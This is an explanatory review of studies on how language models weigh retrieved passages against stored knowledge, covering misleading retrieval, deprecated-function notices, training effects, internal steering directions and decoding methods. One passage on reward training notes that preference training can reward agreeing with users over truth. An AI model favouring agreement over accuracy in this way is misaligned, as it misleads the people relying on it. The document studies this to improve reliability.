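Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, used 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then added three passages to each prompt and varied how many were false. The table shows the percentage of these initially correct questions that each model no longer answered correctly.

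| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| One | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| Two | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| Three | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The most striking figures are in the first row, where none of the passages was deliberately false. A program had picked them from Wikipedia because they shared words with the question and its answer, and many probably did not settle the question. The models were still instructed to use them. GPT-4o lost more known answers going from no passages to three supposedly good ones than going from those to three false ones. The figures count only losses and leave out the questions that retrieval helped a model to answer. The sample was small, so a difference of a few points between rows could easily be chance.

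A system could handle conflicting sources by telling the model which ones are reliable. In artificial tests, models gave more weight to institutions than to social media users, but repetition could reverse that preference. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested source information with real web pages in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They searched Google for 3,180 claims and used GPT-4 to find 611, about a fifth, whose first ten results included both supporting and refuting pages. Three open models then judged the claims from the most relevant paragraphs, with or without a description of each source's record for accuracy.

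Source information helped a little. When the models answered directly, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points with expert ratings alone. On a smaller set of claims where people had confirmed the conflict, the gains were 1 to 3 points with expert ratings and 1 to 5 when the researchers added automatically generated descriptions. The paper's text mentions larger gains, but those comparisons vary the prompting method as well as whether source information is present.

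Accuracy is a poor measure here because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that rejected every claim would score 79.5%. With expert ratings, the three models scored 73.2%, 79.2% and 79.9%. A score that gives equal weight to true and false claims is more informative, and it rose by about 2 points for both Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

Using the ratings earlier in the process worked less well. Removing pages from unreliable sources before they reached the model made almost no difference. Ranking paragraphs partly by credibility lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, probably because the most reputable source doesn't always address the claim. People may find the task just as hard. Four researchers who judged 20 of the claims between them were right 49.5% of the time without source information and 50.3% with expert ratings, but a test this small could have missed a real benefit.

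### Code and changed libraries

Retrieval suits programming because software libraries change after a model's training ends. A function that appears in thousands of training examples may no longer exist, and only the current documentation will show this.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three small Llama models solve Python problems and noted which functions each model used. They then gave each model the same problem with a sentence saying that one of those functions had been removed. The 1-billion-parameter model used the function anyway in 95% of cases, the 3-billion one in 84% and the 8-billion one in 83%. When the notice named a replacement that worked identically, the largest model used only the old function in 52% of its programs, only the new one in 26%, and both in 14%.

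These models resisted false context more on some topics than on others. After a single false sentence, the 8-billion-parameter model kept its stored answer 9% of the time for an Olympic gold medallist and 99% of the time for a capital city. Common Python functions seem closer to capitals, which fits the earlier finding that models are more likely to keep firm answers.

But the notices were invented, and extensive knowledge of Python would make them implausible. Some announced that Python had removed a basic operator, and the largest model did not follow 89% of those. Real documentation would also be longer than one sentence, and longer passages are usually more persuasive. The experiment shows that a brief notice may not be enough to change a small model's well-established behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often a current coding assistant would ignore genuine release notes.

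Larger models kept more of their stored facts, but they also followed the notices about functions more often. To write a program without a familiar function, a model has to accept that the function is gone and find another solution. Larger models may be better at finding one.

### When following the text improves accuracy

Suppose the retrieved text gives the right answer to a share r of questions, and the model's stored answer is right for a share m. If r is greater than m, a model that always follows the text is more accurate than one that always keeps its stored answer.

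The same numbers show what to expect when the two disagree. If errors in the text and in memory are independent, and exactly one of the two is right, the chance that it is the text is:

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)]

With r = 90% and m = 70%, only the text is right on 27% of questions and only memory is right on 7%, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the text 79% of the time (27 out of 34). Subtracting the log-odds of 70% (0.85) from those of 90% (2.20) gives 1.35, which corresponds to the same 79%. In reality, the errors are not independent, because a mistake that is common on the web can appear in both the training text and the search results. That would change the 79%, but the comparison between r and m would still determine which source is better overall.

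Real models follow the text imperfectly, but closely enough for the rule to hold. As a rough check, suppose that a model keeps 99% of its right stored answers when the passage is correct and 18% when it is false, as in MISLEADQA, and that a correct passage fixes 77% of its wrong ones, as Kortukov and colleagues found. If 70% of the model's stored answers are right, retrieval raises accuracy when more than about 72% of the passages are correct. The threshold is about 52% if half the stored answers are right, and about 92% if 90% are. These thresholds are only an illustration, because the rates come from different models and questions.

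Many searches find no answer, and the model's instructions matter in these cases. Suppose the retrieved text contains the right answer for 50% of questions, a wrong one for 10% and none for 40%, and that the model can correctly answer 70% of each group from its stored knowledge. The table compares three ways of answering.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge only | 70% | 30% | 0% |
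| Text only, abstain if it has no answer | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Text if it has an answer, otherwise stored knowledge | 78% | 22% | 0% |

Combining the two sources gives the most right answers. Its advantage over stored knowledge depends only on the passages that contain an answer, and five-sixths of those (83%) are right, compared with the 70% that the model knows. The text-only rule gives the fewest right answers but also the fewest wrong ones. Compared with the combined rule, it gives up 28 right answers for every 12 wrong ones it avoids, so it is the best of the three only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The text-only rule may be reasonable for advice on drug doses but would be a poor choice for a trivia quiz.

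Both r and m vary from question to question. For a fact that changed after training, m is close to zero, so even an unreliable search is an improvement. For the capital of Poland, m is so close to 100% that a search can hardly help. Suppose a model knows the answers to 95% of one half of its questions and 45% of the other half, and the text is right 90% of the time for both halves. The model scores 90% if it always follows the text, and 92.5% if it keeps its stored answers for the first half and follows the text for the second. It can do this only if it can tell which half a question belongs to. In ClashEval, the probability a model assigned to its answer was a useful but imperfect guide.

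## What in training sets the balance, and can it be adjusted?

In ClashEval and several other experiments, models were more likely to keep an answer that the context contradicted when they were confident of it. Nobody programmed this tendency, so it must come from training. Researchers have begun to find out how, mostly by controlling the training data, and others have tried to change the balance between context and stored knowledge after training.

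### Repetition, errors and rare facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. During training, the researchers tested whether the models could recall these facts, whether they could read the same kinds of fact from a passage about someone new, and whether they followed the passage or what they had learned when the two conflicted.

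When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a passage, probably because nothing earlier in the document helped it predict the next fact. When each document described a person twice in different words, the model learned both skills, since it could predict the second description by looking back at the first. But when a passage conflicted with its stored knowledge, it consistently followed the passage, even about facts it could recall with confidence.

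Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the details in the opening paragraph of each document and left the later paragraphs correct, so copying from the opening sometimes gave the wrong answer. The model still preferred the passage early in training, but switched to its stored answers as its recall improved. They attribute the switch to the errors, which limit how reliable copying can be, while recall eventually becomes more reliable. With the switch, the model gradually lost the ability to use information from a passage. By the end of training, it could answer only 31.5% of questions about new people from a passage.

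In real text, a few subjects come up constantly and most come up rarely. When the researchers made their invented people appear just as unevenly, the reading score rose from 31.5% to 84.0%, probably because the model kept encountering people it had not learned well and had to look back at the text. The trained model gave its stored answers about the most common 5% of people and followed the passage about the rarest 5%. Uneven frequency alone was not enough, because without the errors the model mostly followed the passage however confident it was.

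The Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training, went through stages similar to those in the controlled experiment. They learned to use a passage before they could recall many facts. At first they favored the passage, but later they favored their stored answers, most strongly in the largest models. However, nobody varied Pythia's training text to test the cause. Familiarity may work differently for rules than for facts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that rules were less resistant to contrary evidence when they had appeared often in training.

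### Passages the model does not need

Instruction tuning comes after this initial training and has a model imitate good replies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that it increases reliance on context at first but then reduces it, even though many of the examples include a passage. They tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on three sets of instructions and regularly checked how often the models repeated a false answer given in the prompt. For Llama2-7B, the rate rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its average score on standard tests kept improving. The other models and instruction sets showed the same rise and fall.

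The decline almost disappeared when Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of training examples whose answers the model could best predict without the accompanying passage. It remained when they trained only on examples that included a passage, so a shortage of passages was not the cause. It also remained in a test on capital cities after they had removed every training example that mentioned a country or its capital, so the model had not simply learned more facts that contradicted the test passages.

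Some training examples pair a passage with a question the model can already answer from memory, such as which country Lionel Messi plays for. These examples do little to teach the model to use the passage. Early in tuning, the largest errors come from examples the model cannot answer without the passage, so training makes it rely more on passages. Once it has learned to use them, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples it can answer from memory, so training shifts it back towards stored knowledge. Goyal and colleagues proved that this shift happens in a single-layer model under simplifying assumptions.

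Training with relevant text can also have the opposite effect. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were on the right subject. Models trained with more relevant documents scored higher when test documents supported the right answer, but lower when the documents were misleading or missing. Training does less to make a model store information that it can find in the prompt.

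These results are easier to reconcile if training teaches a model to rely on whichever source most easily reduces its errors. Messi's nationality was already in the weights, so the passage was redundant. The exam questions were hard and the models fairly small, so the documents probably helped more than memory did. If so, the effect of adding passages to training data depends on what the model already knows, and the same data could make one model rely more on context and another rely more on memory.

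### Before and after tuning

Comparisons of finished models have produced inconsistent results. Kim and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B before and after instruction tuning. Pythia's context-following rate rose from 5% to 78%, and OLMo's from 39% to 72%. Goyal and colleagues tuned the same Pythia model on an instruction set from the same family and saw context-following rise and then fall. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured only before and after tuning, which would miss a peak in between.

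Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a large fall in three more recent developer-tuned models. They gave each model a false claim, either in one sentence, such as that Messi plays basketball, or in a short passage elaborating on it. The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed the false claim.

| Model | One sentence: before tuning | One sentence: after tuning | Passage: before tuning | Passage: after tuning |
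|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow a bare assertion but hardly protects them against a coherent passage. The contrast is smaller in log-odds than in percentages. Llama's log-odds of following the false claim fell by 1.8 for the one-sentence assertion and by 1.0 for the passage. But the tuned models still followed the false passage nearly every time.

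Developers' own tuning has several stages and uses far more varied data than a single public instruction set, which may explain why these models moved in the opposite direction from Pythia and OLMo. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user's text when the prompt was formatted as a chat. The paper's 2024 version suggests that models may learn to give user-supplied text less weight because few examples in three common instruction sets depend on it.

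### What rewards teach

Developers also train models with rewards or preferences. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, preference training makes agreement more likely whether or not the user is right. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that preference training can reward agreement over truth. A reward for correct answers could raise or lower reliance on context, depending on how often the context is right.

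Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared three kinds of training, all starting from the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
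- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several replies to each prompt, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Before this training, on a set of one-sentence falsehoods, the model gave the context's answer in 55.8% of the replies that gave either that answer or the stored one. Supervised training with many conflicts raised this share to 62.0%, and DPO raised it to 64.6%. Five versions of GRPO raised it by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Even a version that rewarded the model for giving the context's answer in a conflict added only 0.8 points.

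One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model produces, and this model may seldom have produced the context's answer during training. Gupta and Gupta tested this by first using supervised training to make such answers more common. GRPO then added only 0.1 points, so the rarity of those answers cannot be the whole explanation. They also cite two other teams that improved the use of evidence with rewards designed for that purpose, so the result applies to these versions of GRPO and not to reinforcement learning in general.

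DPO had a much larger effect on conflicts like those in its training data, raising the rate to between 94% and 98% in all five models that Gupta and Gupta tried. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 49.2% to 98.0%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell by 9.5 points. That score fell by 3.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and did not fall for the smallest Qwen model.

### A dial inside the model

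None of this training seems to build a new mechanism for choosing between sources. Gupta and Gupta listed the eight attention heads that mattered most in a conflict, before and after training, and the lists shared seven or eight heads. Pandere and colleagues also found that mostly the same heads were involved before and after instruction tuning. Training seems to change how strongly these heads act, which suggests that an engineer could adjust them directly.

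Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single control of this kind. They gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, then asked where Paris is and added an instruction to either use the statement or ignore it. They counted a model as correct only if it answered "England" when told to use the statement and "France" when told to ignore it. After fine-tuning on pairs of such prompts, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 reached 85% to 95% accuracy.

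The researchers then compared each model's internal numbers under the two instructions. In one layer of each model, they found a single direction that encoded which source to use. Moving the numbers along this direction switched which source the model used for its answer. This also worked in versions of the models without the fine-tuning, and with prompts that contained neither instruction.

Gupta and Gupta found a similar direction by taking the average of the model's internal numbers when it followed the context and subtracting the average when it followed memory. Adding this direction to the model without DPO training recovered 35% of the gain from DPO, with no noticeable side effects. Subtracting it from the DPO-trained model removed most of the gain, but the model also gave more replies that matched neither the context nor its memory.

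### Context-aware decoding

A simpler adjustment leaves the inside of the model alone and changes how it picks each token. Shi and colleagues introduced this method, called context-aware decoding, in 2023. The program runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without, and combines the two scores for every possible next token:

z = (1 + α)·z_with − α·z_without

Here z_with and z_without are a token's scores with and without the passage, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0, the model answers as usual. A positive α subtracts some of what the model would have said without the passage, which amplifies whatever the passage changed. The program then picks a token in the normal way and repeats the calculation for the next one.

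Suppose the only possible answers are Warsaw, which the model has stored, and London, which the passage gives. Without the passage, the log-odds of London are −2, a probability of 12%. With it, they are −0.5, or 38%, so the model would still answer "Warsaw". At α = 1, the new log-odds are:

2 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−2) = 1

London now has a probability of 73%, so the model switches to that answer. The passage had shifted the log-odds by 1.5, and the adjustment doubled this shift to 3. In general, the method multiplies the shift by 1 + α.

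Here the adjustment turned a right answer into a wrong one. It can also do the reverse, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the passage is true. Suppose the stored answer is Argentina, the former world champions, and the passage correctly reports Spain's victory in 2026. With the same starting numbers, the method again raises the probability of the passage's answer from 38% to 73%, which this time corrects an error.

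The measured benefits of such methods are modest. *TruthfulRAG*, by Liu, Shang and Zhang, tested COIECD, a later decoding method that also favours the passage. On four sets of questions with conflicts between the passage and the model's stored knowledge, COIECD raised the average score from 68.8% to 70.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.2% to 63.3% in Mistral-7B. These tests appear to count the passage's answer as correct, so a higher score would mean more errors if the passages were false. When the passages did not contradict the model, COIECD lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.4 points on one set and 0.8 on another. Those losses may not be typical, because OpenAI does not release all the probabilities the method needs.

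### Why one dial cannot fix both errors

When a passage conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the model can err by accepting a false passage or by rejecting a true one. Suppose it meets 100 such conflicts, with a true passage in 70 and a false one in 30, and follows 80% of the true passages and 60% of the false ones. The table shows how many errors it would make if an adjustment raised or lowered the log-odds of following every passage by 1.

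| Adjustment | True passages rejected | False passages followed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Rely more on context | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Rely less on context | 28 | 11 | 39 |

Relying more on context gives the best overall result here because most of the passages are true, but it also makes the model follow more of the false ones. Relying less on context has the opposite effect, so each adjustment reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The log-odds of following a true passage are 0.98 higher than those of following a false one, and the adjustment doesn't change this gap. Reducing both errors requires widening the gap by using something that differs between true and false passages, such as the source, the coherence of the text or the model's confidence in its own answer.

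Minder and colleagues' dial has the same limit. Their models chose the right source because the prompt specified which one to use, and a user who does not know whether a document is true cannot give that instruction. Kim and colleagues suggest setting the balance for each use through the proportion of errors in the later training data, with more errors for a system that searches the web and fewer for one that reads a curated legal database. This can help if the error rate is known, but the system would still treat true and false passages within each collection alike.

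Training on only one kind of example can do more harm than a simple shift in the balance between context and stored knowledge would. To increase reliance on context, Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to a set of training instructions. The tuned model followed false biographies more often, as they intended, but its accuracy on an ordinary reading test with true passages fell from 76% to 62%. In the added examples, the correct answer was never the one the model already knew, so the model may have learned to avoid familiar answers as well as to read the passage. The training also didn't help with a different kind of conflict, in which the user asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending.

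Augenstein's group compared many techniques for adjusting how models use context, from prompts to changes inside the model. Augenstein reports that no technique was clearly best. Larger models used context better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them with the technique that suited it best.

### Training on matched contexts

Sun, Chow and colleagues tried to make models less likely to follow misleading context without making them ignore correct context. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and other subjects. Each question comes in four versions: with no added context, with context suggesting a wrong answer, with context suggesting the right answer, and with irrelevant context. A model that ignores all added context would do well on the misleading version but gain nothing from the correct one.

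Their main measure of susceptibility is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when given the misleading context. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The first two are strong models, though newer ones have since overtaken them. The form of the context mattered a great deal. A false retrieved document made GPT-5.5 change 25.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, but a user's mistaken belief changed none.

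The training method, SCOPE, has four steps:

1. Find questions that the model answers correctly alone but gets wrong with misleading context. These come from a separate pool, not from the benchmark.
2. Save one correct reply and the wrong reply that followed the context.
3. Attach this pair of replies to all four versions of the question.
4. Use DPO to make the correct reply more likely than the wrong one, with equal numbers of examples from each version.

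The researchers compared SCOPE with three alternatives: a warning in the prompt, supervised training on the same correct replies, and DPO on misleading examples alone. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows the share of right answers that the misleading context turned into wrong ones.

| Model and method | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
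| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| Supervised training | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Supervised training | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
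| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

Training only on misleading examples reduced Llama's accuracy with correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% it scored with no context. A model that ignored the context would have scored about the same with or without it, so Llama had probably learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggested. The same training reduced Qwen's accuracy with correct context by only 2.7 points.

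SCOPE was the only method that improved both models' accuracy with misleading context without lowering any of the other three scores. Its advantage over a simple warning was small, however. With misleading context, the warning raised Qwen's accuracy by 17.7 points and SCOPE raised it by 18.2. SCOPE mainly avoided the losses that the warning caused in other conditions. The warning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.6 points with correct context and 1.7 with no context, and Llama's by 1.3 and 0.5. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

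SCOPE (Selective Context Preference Optimization) may also teach a model less about when to trust a source than its name implies. The model could already answer the training questions without context, so it can do well in training by ignoring the context. Training did not increase the benefit of correct context, which raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 after, and Qwen's by 3.6 before and 3.1 after. Training on examples that the model gets wrong alone and the context corrects would teach it more directly to accept corrections.

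The choice of examples still mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen on unmatched pairs of replies instead of matched ones, its accuracy with misleading context was 8 points lower, at 72.7%. There was less sign that training improved Qwen's judgement in general. On a separate test in which users stated mistaken beliefs, its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.3%, but it followed the user's belief 18.0% of the time both before and after training.

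### Breaking a conflict into claims

Other methods leave the model unchanged and have it compare the passage with its own knowledge before it answers. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step prompt. The model states the answer that the passage supports, states the answer from its own knowledge, and compares the two. If they differ, it identifies the claim responsible and checks whether that claim contradicts established history or science. It then gives a final answer.

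Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,250 questions with altered passages. Its accuracy was 63.0% with an ordinary prompt and 78.1% with the five steps. A simple instruction to use the passage unless it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, about two-thirds of the full gain. The five steps helped most when the passage contained a swapped name, raising accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0%. They made almost no difference when the passage contained added distracting evidence (68.8% and 69.9%). Three Claude models gained 2 to 5 points on average.

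Gemini did not get all these answers from memory. With no passage, it answered only 43.7% of the questions in the swapped-name group correctly, about half of its score with the five steps. It may have worked out the original name from clues in the rest of the passage. An invented passage would be less likely to contain such clues.

These scores also don't measure how often the model would reject a true correction. Its check for violations of established facts could lead it to reject a passage that reports a recent change, because it judges what is established from its training. The model also gave its own answer with the passage in the prompt, so that answer may differ from the one it would give without the passage. Asking for it in a separate prompt without the passage would avoid this.

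Liu and colleagues' method, TruthfulRAG, also breaks passages into claims, but with the opposite aim. It extracts facts from the retrieved text and links those relevant to the question into short chains. It then measures whether each chain makes the model less certain of its answer than it was without any text. It treats a large rise in uncertainty as a sign that the chain contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and has the model answer from the chains that produce such a rise.

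On the four sets of conflict questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8%. Scores also rose when passage and model agreed, from 89.9% to 93.2% on one set and from 97.9% to 98.3% on another. A different method, based on special prompts, cut the 89.9% to 44.1%, slightly below the model's score with no passage at all. But TruthfulRAG selects the facts that contradict the model on the assumption that they are right, so a false claim that made the model uncertain would pass the same filter.
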